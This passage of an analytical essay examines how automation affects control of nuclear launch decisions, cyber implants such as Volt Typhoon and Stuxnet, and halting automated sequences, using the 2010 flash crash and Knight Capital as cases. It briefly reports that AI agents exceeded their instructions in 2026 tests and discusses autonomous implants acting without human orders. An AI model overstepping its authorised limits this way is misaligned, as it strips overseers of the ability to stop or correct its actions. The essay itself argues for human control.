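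Unredacted (2011), the National Security Archive's blog, reports an estimate that American war plans would have killed 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.3 million in Poland. In January 1962 Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs what the plan would do to Poland. General David Shoup, head of the Marine Corps, had already objected to killing millions of Chinese in a war that might not involve China. John Rubel, a Pentagon official who was present, recalled that none of the other commanders supported him.

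*The Origins of Overkill* (1983), by the historian David Alan Rosenberg, traces how the plan grew so large. Eisenhower had wanted a joint plan partly to stop the services from duplicating one another's work. In late 1960 he sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to inspect it, who reported that it used far more weapons than necessary. Eisenhower said the findings frightened the devil out of him, but he approved the plan and left office weeks later. The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) shows that some top commanders had also objected to the scale of destruction. Burr, the collection's editor, quotes Admiral Roy Johnson, a deputy director of the planning staff, as saying that overkill had "built up the prestige" of Strategic Air Command and justified a larger budget. Johnson came from the Navy, a rival service, but his explanation fits the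 motives that Posen, Snyder and Van Evera attributed to military organizations in general.

### Adding options

McNamara had the plan rewritten, and from 1962 it offered five main kinds of attack. On paper, a president could now strike Soviet nuclear forces and spare the cities. But the planners kept their high standards for destruction. According to the National Security Archive (2018), a Joint Staff review of June 1964 still required 95 percent damage to the most important nuclear targets. One of the options was meant to destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society.

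In 1973 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, complained that it would be "the height of immorality" to have no option except one that killed 80 million people. In January 1974 Nixon signed NSDM-242, which directed the Pentagon to plan limited strikes. The aim was to end a nuclear war early by leaving the enemy something to lose and both governments time to negotiate. The first war plan written under the directive took effect two years later. Presidents Carter and Reagan issued further directives, PD-59 and NSDD-13, both collected by the National Security Archive (2020).

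The defense secretary turned a president's directive on nuclear war into more detailed guidance, the Joint Chiefs turned that into instructions, and planners in Omaha chose the targets and weapons. Few civilians ever saw the last stage. In 1989 Dick Cheney, then defense secretary, let Franklin Miller, a civilian official, examine it. In *The Bomb* (2020), the journalist Fred Kaplan reports that Miller's team found 689 weapons aimed at Moscow and its surroundings. The planners had applied the damage standards to one target after another, and nobody had asked how much destruction the president's guidance required overall. Some of the "limited" attacks were so large that the Soviets would hardly have seen them as limited. The review roughly halved the number of weapons the plan needed.

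Miller's work is good evidence for Krasner's view that leaders can change routines if they make the effort. But the change took a determined official, a defense secretary's backing and about two years, far longer than leaders would have in a crisis.

Limited options also needed working communications. To fire a few missiles, wait for a reply and then decide whether to fire more, a president had to stay in touch with his forces and with the enemy. An attack on Washington could have cut both links. Even an excellent limited plan could be of little use if nobody could control the war after the first exchange.

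### From warning to launch

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 15 or less. American satellites detect the heat of a launch within about a minute, and ground radars can confirm the missile's path some minutes later. Officers at the warning center assess the data, and if they think the threat may be real, senior commanders and then the president join a conference call.

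A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase containing war plans and emergency instructions. The president may consult advisers but does not need their consent. He chooses an option and identifies himself with a code, and the military sends the order to the crews. Crews can launch land-based missiles within minutes of receiving the order, while submarines take somewhat longer. A president could recall bombers in flight, but nobody can recall a missile after launch.

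If detection, assessment and the conference call take ten minutes, and sending the order and launching the missiles take another ten, a president facing missiles from Russia would have ten minutes left to decide. If the missiles came from a nearby submarine, he would have no time. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

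These limits apply only if the president wants to launch before the enemy's missiles land. Officially, the United States could also absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that this was no longer a realistic choice. The United States had so few command posts and communications sites that a small part of the Soviet force could have cut the president off from his weapons. The war plan also required more damage than the surviving missiles could inflict. Staffs therefore prepared and rehearsed for launching on warning, after sensors had reported an attack but before the first explosion. Blair thought the Soviet military had drifted toward launching on warning too.

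General George Lee Butler, the last head of Strategic Air Command, later said much the same about the American plan. Officials have replied that launching on warning is one option and that no president has to use it. The United States also keeps missile submarines at sea, which an enemy could not easily find and destroy. The reply is right about the law and the submarines, but Blair's claim was about which choice the system made easy. A president would hear that hundreds of missiles were about to be lost and that his staff had a finished plan for using them. Refusing that plan would be harder than withholding the reprisal was for Kennedy, though nobody can know what any particular president would have done.

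### When the warnings were false

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the aim of nuclear command as "always/never", meaning that the weapons should always work when a president orders their use and never go off otherwise. Almost anything that makes a quick launch easier also makes a mistaken one more likely.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a single warning proves. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, that the sensors never miss one, and that they raise a serious false alarm about once a year. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

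P = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 1/365)

The chance that a single alarm is real is about 1 in 2,700. If a second, independent set of sensors with the same error rate agrees, the chance rises to about 12 percent, and a third raises it to 98 percent. In a crisis, when leaders might put the daily chance of attack at 1 percent, a single alarm would seem 79 percent likely to be real. Leaders are therefore most likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, when believing it is most dangerous. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, but in the best-known cases one fault caused false warnings at several headquarters at once.

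On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning center in Colorado, at Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and within about six minutes they decided that the attack was not real.

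On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed missiles on their way, and bomber crews started their engines. The officers noticed that the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense and that different headquarters were seeing different attacks. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. The warning center's computers constantly sent out test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. The same fault returned three days later.

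During one of these alarms, probably the one on 3 June, an aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night to report that missiles were coming. Brzezinski asked for confirmation before waking the President. He learned in a further call that the alarm was false.

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, although he did not yet know this. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing so far. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov probably does not deserve the sole credit that popular accounts often give him for preventing a war. He kept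 a false report from reaching his superiors as a real one, but he could not launch anything, and they would have wanted radar confirmation too.

Checking with the sensors was part of the American officers' job. No routine included treating a strange pattern of numbers as a sign of a broken computer, delaying a call to the president, or asking whether five missiles made strategic sense. Designers now know about these responses and could write each of them into software. Better software might also have recognized the reflections in 1983. But no warning system has ever recorded a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train and test an AI system on simulated ones. Data from a simulated attack caused the 1979 alarm, and a system trained on simulations might have been especially likely to classify it as real.

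### What Perimeter did automatically

Soviet leaders faced the same shortage of time, and American missiles stationed in Western Europe from 1983 made it worse. Their engineers built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", which became operational in 1985. David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing partly on the account of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it.

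In peacetime the system was dormant. In a crisis the leadership or the General Staff could activate it, which gave advance permission for a launch. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions, while other equipment checked whether the General Staff could still communicate. If there had been explosions and the communication links had failed, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles.

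The monitoring was therefore automatic, as was the relay of orders once the command rockets were in the air, but people had to activate the system and launch the rockets. According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a version without the officers, but the government did not build it. The officers may have been a weaker safeguard than they seem, because they would have been cut off from Moscow with a short list of conditions that had all been met, and their superiors had chosen them to follow the list.

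Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to avoid launching on warning. A leader who doubted an alarm could activate the system and wait, knowing that someone would retaliate even if he was killed. This is a good argument whether or not the enemy knows about the system. To deter an attack, however, the Soviet government would have had to announce Perimeter, and it kept the system secret. Blair made it widely known only in 1993. A Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in service.

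The United States relied mostly on people to solve the same problem. Eisenhower authorized certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach the president, a practice called predelegation. From the 1960s to 1991, the Air Force also kept rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but an officer had to launch the rockets.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

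In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both worked at Air Force educational institutions, argued that new weapons were leaving too little time for the American launch routine. Stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly very fast and can maneuver, might arrive with little or no warning. An enemy might then believe it could kill the president before he gave an order. Lowther and McGiffin doubted that other remedies, such as better warning and forces more likely to survive an attack, would be enough. They suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces, using decisions leaders had made beforehand.

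Critics replied within weeks. Luke O'Brien, an Army officer, argued in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that American submarines already guaranteed retaliation, so no machine had to act within minutes. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, said that nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate to use AI. Others pointed out that an enemy or a third party could feed such a system false data. Language models have since readily used nuclear weapons in Payne's simulated crises, which has added to these doubts, although nobody has proposed giving such models control of nuclear weapons.

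The disagreement is over what a surprise attack would destroy. If it destroyed only the land-based missiles, submarines could still retaliate hours or days later, so automation would gain little. Automation is easier to justify if the attack would kill everyone who could order retaliation, because submarines would not deter an attacker who expected them to receive no orders. But predelegation and a clear line of succession also address that danger, and they leave the decision with people who can ask whether the attack is real.

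Even a very reliable automatic system would pose a serious risk over time. If it had one chance in a thousand of launching by mistake in any year, the chance over 50 years would be about 5 percent. If two rivals ran such systems, it would be nearly 10 percent, not counting the possibility that one system reacts to the other. Lowther and McGiffin could argue that deterrence prevents wars, but to be worth having, their system would have to lower the yearly risk of a deliberate attack by more than one in a thousand, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that.

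### Official positions in late 2026

On 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom have a broader formula that covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. According to the National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China’s pledge on human control*, the US defense act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI must not compromise the principle of keeping a human in the loop when the United States uses nuclear weapons.

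The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, of 1 December 2025, demanded human control over all nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that such systems would not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

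Three of the governments that voted no had already promised human control, so the vote does not show that they want machines to launch missiles. The resolution went beyond those promises by covering entire command systems and calling on governments to report on them. The United States also objects to the UN as the forum. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American warning against "a global governance regime", though the warning concerned a separate resolution on military AI in general. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* ("Digital War and Military AI") reports that in the debates of autumn 2026 the United States again called the UN the wrong place to discuss the military use of "superintelligence", the Trump administration's word for AI. India told the same UN committee on 19 October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear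 weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The 2025 resolution cites no comparable declaration by Russia.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account, in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is more general and says only that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.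 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it.

Bessent's version covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", and he did not say which actions count as major. The 2024 statement covers only the final decision. A government could comply with it while software assessed the warning, estimated the size of the attack and recommended a response, as long as a president approved the launch. The president might have six minutes to do so, and the procedure might no longer include officers like those who telephoned the radar sites in 1979. The French and British wording would require people to keep making such checks, if checking a warning counts as critical to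 informing the decision.

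## Cyber operations prepared in advance and hard to recall

Governments that want to be able to launch a cyber attack on a power grid in a war have to break into its computers during peacetime, because the attack needs months or years of work inside that particular grid's systems. The owner can undo this work at any time by replacing a machine, whereas a nuclear missile can sit in its silo for decades and still be ready to launch within minutes.

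### Access that wears out

The attacker first needs a way into the network, such as a software flaw or a stolen password. The attacker then has to avoid detection, often with the help of an implant, which is hidden software placed in an opponent's network for later use. To do more than steal files, the attacker must also learn which computers control which machinery and prepare something that works on that equipment. Little of this work can be reused against a different target. The network's owner can also ruin it without knowing about the intruder, by installing a routine update or changing suppliers.

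An attacker who has a 5 percent chance of losing a foothold each month has a 54 percent chance of still holding it after a year and a 29 percent chance after two. If a plan needs three such footholds, the chance of still having all three after a year is 16 percent. The attacker therefore has to keep renewing them, much as the German railway staff renewed its timetable.

Smeets (2018) argues in *A Matter of Time* that this short life sets cyberweapons apart from other arms. How long one lasts depends on the flaw it exploits, the access it needs, its payload (the code that does the damage), the attacker and the defender. Smeets concludes that short-lived weapons favor great powers, presumably because they can keep replacing them.

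An attacker can use the same cyberweapon again, sometimes on the same target, until the victim notices the attack, finds the flaw, analyzes the code and installs a fix. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, makes this argument against the claim by some writers that a cyberweapon works only once.

### The pressure to use it early

A weapon that may stop working next week gives its owner a reason to use it this week. How strong the reason is depends on what the weapon is worth. Say that a war would cost a government W, and that a cyber attack at the start would reduce the cost by A. Attacking now makes war certain. If the government waits a week, diplomacy has a chance p of preventing the war, and the government has a chance q of losing its access. Waiting is better if

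p · (W − A) > (1 − p) · q · A

The left side is the expected benefit of avoiding the war, and the right side is the expected loss from having to fight it without the cyber attack. With invented values of 100 for W, 20 for A and 10 percent for p, the left side is 8. If the chance of losing access is 30 percent, the right side is 5.4 and the government should wait. If the opponent has started searching its networks and the chance is 60 percent, the right side is 10.8 and the government should attack. But if the attack is worth only 5, waiting is better even when the government is sure to lose its access. The pressure to attack early is serious only for attacks that leaders expect to make a large difference to the war.

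This resembles the haste of 1914, when military staffs feared they would lose ground if they delayed by a few days. But a late mobilization still produced an army, while a government that loses its access may have nothing to attack with. The people who place an implant also choose its target years before a crisis, whereas Russia began mobilizing in the last week of one, with some idea of who its enemies were. An implant in one country's port systems cannot be moved to another country the way Conrad's corps eventually were.

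Mobilization was also hard to hide and hard to mistake for anything else. Implants are hidden, and a government that finds one cannot easily tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage, because both require much the same access. Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that governments break into foreign networks partly to defend themselves, and that a government that discovers such an intrusion has good reason to assume the worst. It may make the discovery during a crisis, when it has the least time to find out what the intrusion is for.

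### Nitro Zeus

In the early years of the Obama administration, the United States prepared to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and important parts of its power grid if talks over Iran's nuclear program failed and led to war. Sanger and Mazzetti, in *U.S. Had Cyberattack Plan If Iran Nuclear Dispute Led to Conflict*, report that the plan, called Nitro Zeus, involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel at its height and cost tens of millions of dollars. The Americans placed implants in Iranian networks to "prepare the battlefield". The plan was meant to assure President Obama that he had alternatives short of full-scale war, according to a passage from the same report quoted by Lin (2016) in *What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack*.

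The administration shelved Nitro Zeus after the 2015 nuclear agreement, according to The Washington Times (2016). That counts against the idea that governments use such access before they lose it. The planners had spent years gaining theirs and must have expected some of it to expire, but the president gave it up when diplomacy succeeded. However, Iran and the United States were never on the brink of war during the talks, so restraint was fairly easy. The account also comes mostly from anonymous officials and a documentary film.

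Shelving a plan also does not remove the implants. The Americans could have deleted theirs, left them dormant or kept using them to spy, and Iran had no way to check. By contrast, when an army demobilizes, the other side can see the reservists go home. If Iranian engineers had found an implant in the power grid in the last month of the talks, they could not have known that it belonged to a plan for use only if the talks failed.

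### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented current case is a Chinese state hacking group that American officials call Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organizations, including some on the Pacific island of Guam, which has large American bases. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* gives several reasons for thinking the group was preparing for sabotage in a crisis. The group had kept access to some networks for at least five years and returned to the same organizations to renew it. After stealing passwords, it did very little except study the network. In one case it had reached a control system and could have moved on to another.

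The agencies had "high confidence" in this reading and said the pattern did not fit ordinary spying. The security firm Dragos reached the same view about a closely related group it found inside American utilities in 2025. Its chief executive, Robert Lee, said what the group learned there was "only useful for disrupting or causing destruction", according to SoylentNews.

In October 2026, researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen described how the hacking group Volt Typhoon hides its traffic. The group relays it through hacked routers and other devices, which it takes over for one session and then abandons. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group can build a new chain of relays in under two minutes and that Lumen has notified hundreds of victims. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*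 (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the campaign also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing DiMolfetta's outlet, Nextgov, reports that the targets were concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas. Lumen took this as a sign that the group was preparing to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific.

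Official statements have not always separated sabotage from spying. The 2025 US threat assessment named Volt Typhoon as a campaign to prepare attacks on infrastructure, MeriTalk reports. The 2026 edition did not mention it, according to BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, but still ranked China as the most persistent cyber threat to American infrastructure, according to WaterISAC, a security body for water utilities. In October 2026 Chris Butera, a CISA official, said that groups linked to Beijing meant to disrupt critical functions "at a future time of their choosing", according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*. But he was commenting on an FBI advisory, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), which dealt with other hackers and described the theft of emails and passwords. Officials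 told McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, that Volt Typhoon's targets suited both sabotage and spying.

Sabotage explains the intrusions into water and power controls better than spying does, because those systems hold little worth stealing. It is less convincing as an explanation for all of the hundreds of intrusions, since the victims include universities and IT firms. China publicly denies involvement, but the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The newspaper said the Americans took the remarks as an indirect admission and a warning. If the Americans were right, China got some use out of the implants as a threat even after the United States had found them.

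The campaign is also a partial test of whether the risk of losing access pushes attackers to use it early. The United States exposed Volt Typhoon in 2023, and the FBI disrupted one of its relay networks that December. The group did not attack in response. It moved more of its work to the new relays, which it had begun building before the FBI's operation, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). But the United States and China were at peace, so the group had years to replace what it lost, whereas it might have only days if it were exposed during a blockade of Taiwan.

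### Code that spread too far

In all these cases a person would still have had to start the attack. Stuxnet and NotPetya could not work that way because they spread from computer to computer by themselves.

Security researchers found the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it changed the speed of the centrifuges and may have wrecked about 1,000 of them. The plant had no direct internet connection, so the attackers could not count on reaching the worm once it was inside and had to write the limits on its behavior into the code beforehand.

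*W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, a 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec, describes three limits built into Stuxnet's code. The code did physical damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, which matched the one at Natanz. A copy on a USB stick would infect no more than three computers. After 24 June 2012, the code would stop spreading.

Stuxnet still reached about 100,000 computers, some 40 percent of them outside Iran. The limit on USB sticks did not contain it because it could also spread across office networks. Its expiry date came two years after it was discovered, and by then engineers around the world had studied it. The target check seems to have worked, since nobody has shown that Stuxnet damaged another plant, but the check did not prevent the expense of removing harmless copies or keep the operation secret.

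NotPetya did much more harm. According to the American and British governments, Russian military intelligence released it on 27 June 2017 through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. It scrambled the data on every computer it reached and was disguised as ransomware, but paying did not bring the data back. The security firm ESET found that the intruders had been inside M.E.Doc's updates since April and had collected the official registration number of each company that used the program, so they could have chosen individual companies to attack.

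NotPetya's operators released code that did not distinguish between targets. It spread mainly through connected internal networks rather than by searching the whole internet, which may have seemed likely to keep it in Ukraine, but multinational companies' networks cross borders. Andy Greenberg's *Sandworm* (2019) traces the infection of the Danish shipping company Maersk to a single computer in Odesa that ran the accounting program M.E.Doc. NotPetya also hit the American drug maker Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft, and a White House estimate put the total damage at $10 billion. The operators may not have cared about foreign victims, or may have wanted to punish firms for doing business in Ukraine. In that case the spread was not a design failure, but they still could not have stopped it after release if the Russian government had changed its mind.

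### What operators can still call back

A dormant implant is the easiest to recall, because its owners can delete it or never use it. In 2012, after researchers exposed a spying program called Flame, its operators sent a command that erased it from some infected computers. The command reached only machines still in contact with servers the operators controlled.

An attack that needs a final command can be called off until someone sends it, and it won't happen if the link fails. An attack on a timer goes ahead unless someone stops it. In April 2022 Russian hackers set malicious code to cut power at Ukrainian substations at a fixed hour, and defenders found it in time. Had Moscow wanted to cancel, its hackers would have needed to get back in before the deadline, and the attack would have gone ahead if they had lost their connection. Perimeter's designers also treated lost contact as a reason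 to proceed, but they left the last step to officers in a bunker.

Self-spreading code cannot be recalled reliably. A built-in off switch helps only if every copy can receive the signal, and other people may find the switch. WannaCry, a worm that American officials blame on North Korea, stopped spreading in May 2017 after a British researcher registered a web address that the code checked before running, without knowing that this would stop it. Because defenders could use such a switch, attackers are unlikely to want one. An expiry date avoids this problem, but it has to be early enough to limit the spread, and it relies on the infected computer's clock.

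### Evidence of restraint

Several researchers doubt that cyber operations put much pressure on leaders. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue that long preparation and uncertain results make these operations poor tools for escalation. A leader who wants to retaliate immediately may have no access to a suitable target, and the effects are usually temporary. Secrecy also lets both sides play down what happened. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* likewise describes past operations as messier and less successful than media coverage suggests.

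Jacquelyn Schneider studied wargames that American officials and officers played between 2011 and 2016. In five of the six games, players launched cyber attacks only after conventional fighting had begun, partly because they worried about escalation. They also rarely answered a cyber attack with force. The games are better evidence about Americans than about others, and people may take more or fewer risks when nothing real is at stake.

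In a later set of games, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 580 players handle a crisis between two nuclear powers. Some teams had a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command system, some knew that their own system was vulnerable, and some had both or neither. Fear of being vulnerable did not lead teams to use nuclear weapons first. But teams that were confident in their cyber weapon tended to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively, and vulnerable teams were more inclined to delegate or automate launch authority.

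These results fit the inequality above reasonably well. Leaders expect to gain too little from most cyber attacks to start a war over them, so they wait. The exceptions are attacks that seem decisive, and overconfident leaders overestimate how decisive an attack would be. Smeets (2018), in *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, finds that leaders call for these capabilities without a clear idea of their advantages, which is another reason to expect such mistakes.

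### Faster access with AI

AI has made at least the first step much quicker. In July 2026 a Chinese engineer released ARTEX, an AI system for testing network security, and criminals and probably spies soon adopted it. The FBI warned in November that attackers using ARTEX had sometimes gone from choosing a target to full administrative access in less than three hours, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*. The bureau also said that it let people with little expertise attack several organizations at once. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that US officials believe intruders used ARTEX against systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

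The three-hour figure comes from the quickest cases. To control a power station, an attacker with administrative access to an office network would also need to understand the station's machinery and prepare an attack that fits it, which may still take months. No public evidence shows ARTEX doing this.

If attackers can replace lost access faster, they should feel less pressure to strike early at targets where access is hard to get. In the example where a government had a 60 percent chance of losing its access within a week, attacking was the better choice. If AI gives it an even chance of regaining lost access within that week, the risk of ending the week without access falls to 30 percent, and waiting becomes better. Defenders can also use AI to find intruders and fix flaws faster, which raises the risk again. It is hard to predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more, and the answer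 probably differs between a well-staffed bank and a small water utility.

Easier access also leads governments to place more implants, which gives opponents more chances to find one. If each implant has a 2 percent chance of being discovered in a given month, an opponent has an 18 percent chance of finding at least one out of ten that month, and a 98 percent chance of finding at least one out of 200. Victims might get used to these discoveries and stop treating each one as a sign of war, but during a crisis they might also conclude that a widespread attack is about to begin.

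The tools themselves are also hard to recall. ARTEX's developer stopped publishing its code in October 2026, after reports of misuse, but copies and rebranded versions still circulate, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data*. NotPetya spread partly through a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency.

### An implant that decides for itself

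Defenders look for messages between an implant and its operators, and Volt Typhoon works hard to disguise them. An AI agent inside the network could avoid most of this traffic by working out its next steps alone. It might find a new hiding place when the owner replaced a server, without a command from anyone in Beijing or Washington. Militaries will find this attractive because it makes the access last longer, but fewer messages also mean fewer chances to order the agent to stop.

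The temptation to let an agent act on its own is greatest for the attack itself. A country that expects war may cut its power companies off from foreign networks, which would make an implant waiting for a final command useless. To avoid this, the implant's owners could tell the agent to attack on its own once the war had started. They would have to define the start of a war by what the agent could observe from inside a power company, such as a lost connection or an emergency order to staff. A storm or a precautionary alert could produce both, and the owners could not revise the conditions after losing contact with the agent. The conditions that Kennedy's advisers wrote on 23 October 1962 were already a poor fit four days later, but people were still able to reconsider them.

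An agent may also go beyond its instructions, as several did in tests in 2026. A mistake inside a foreign power grid would look to the victim like a deliberate attack.

The safer arrangement lets an agent maintain access but requires a fresh, authenticated order from a person before the agent damages anything, with permission that lapses after a few hours. Operators would also have to keep the destructive code off the target network until that order is given, because an agent with enough freedom might otherwise use it without permission. With these limits, some of a government's implants will fail on the first day of a war, when it most wants them to work.

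## Stopping an automated military sequence

An order to stop an operation takes time to work. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong and decide to stop, and the order then has to reach the units or machines, which have to obey it. If these stages take n, d, s and o minutes, a halt succeeds only if

n + d + s + o < f

where f is the time between the moment something goes wrong and the first step that nobody can undo. The table applies this, with invented numbers, to a rocket strike in which a staff has put the wrong building on its target list.

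| Minutes | Run by people | Run by software | Software with a 15-minute hold before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | 90 | 2 | 2 |
| Decide to stop | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Send the order | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Obey it | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total time to halt | 150 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Time until launch | 360 | 4 | 19 |
| Margin | 210 | −8.2 | 6.8 |

In this example, software makes the halt about 12 times faster, because it can flag a doubtful entry and send an order almost instantly, but it makes the strike 90 times faster, so the rockets launch eight minutes before anyone can stop them. Most of the remaining delay in halting the strike is the time people need to decide, which faster software does little to shorten. A 15-minute hold before launch gives them enough time, and the strike still takes 19 minutes instead of six hours. A five-minute hold would be too short, and a hold of any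 length after launch would be useless.

### The stock market crash of 2010

Stock markets provide better evidence about runaway software than wars do, because exchanges record every order. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) reports that American shares lost $862 billion in value within 20 minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Shares soon regained most of that value.

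A fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the firm used an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. US regulators found that the firm had taken more than five hours to complete an earlier sale of the same size, when it traded partly by hand and used algorithms that considered price and time.

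The rule worked as long as heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. But that afternoon, much of the trading came from firms whose automated systems bought contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. This raised the volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster into a falling market.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased and prices began to recover. Slides from the SEC (2010), the US stock market regulator, also date the rebound from this pause. Five seconds was too short for anyone to assess the market, but the pause probably worked because most of the traders were also software and it gave new buy orders time to arrive. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought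 the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. People would need time to work out what such news meant.

The pause stopped the market, but the fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, when prices were already rising. Many individual shares also kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too fast, but other exchanges had no such rule. Regulators suspected that this mismatch made the crash worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*, presumably because orders moved to exchanges with fewer buyers. ForexLive notes that the New York exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities ran at least 5 to 20 seconds late for more than five minutes. A trader relying on them could have missed the whole futures pause. Regulators soon introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares, which applied on every exchange at once.

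A partial halt can be dangerous in a military operation too. If a halt order reaches the aircraft sent to attack air defenses but not the bombers behind them, the bombers fly into defenses that still work. Exchanges could later cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices that afternoon, but a commander cannot undo an air strike.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it could not stop its own software. The SEC explained the failure in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the customer's order was filled. A technician had installed a new version on seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held old code that no longer tracked how much of an order had been filled. When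 the market opened, this code kept sending orders for shares the customers had already bought or sold. Knight made more than four million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the firm did not treat such messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. The firm also had no written procedure for this kind of emergency. While the software kept trading, engineers guessed that the new version was at fault and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old code there as well. Knight would have lost far less if it had shut everything down before looking for the cause. A trading firm can do that, but an air defense crew that shuts down its radar may leave itself open to attack.

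### When automated systems respond to each other

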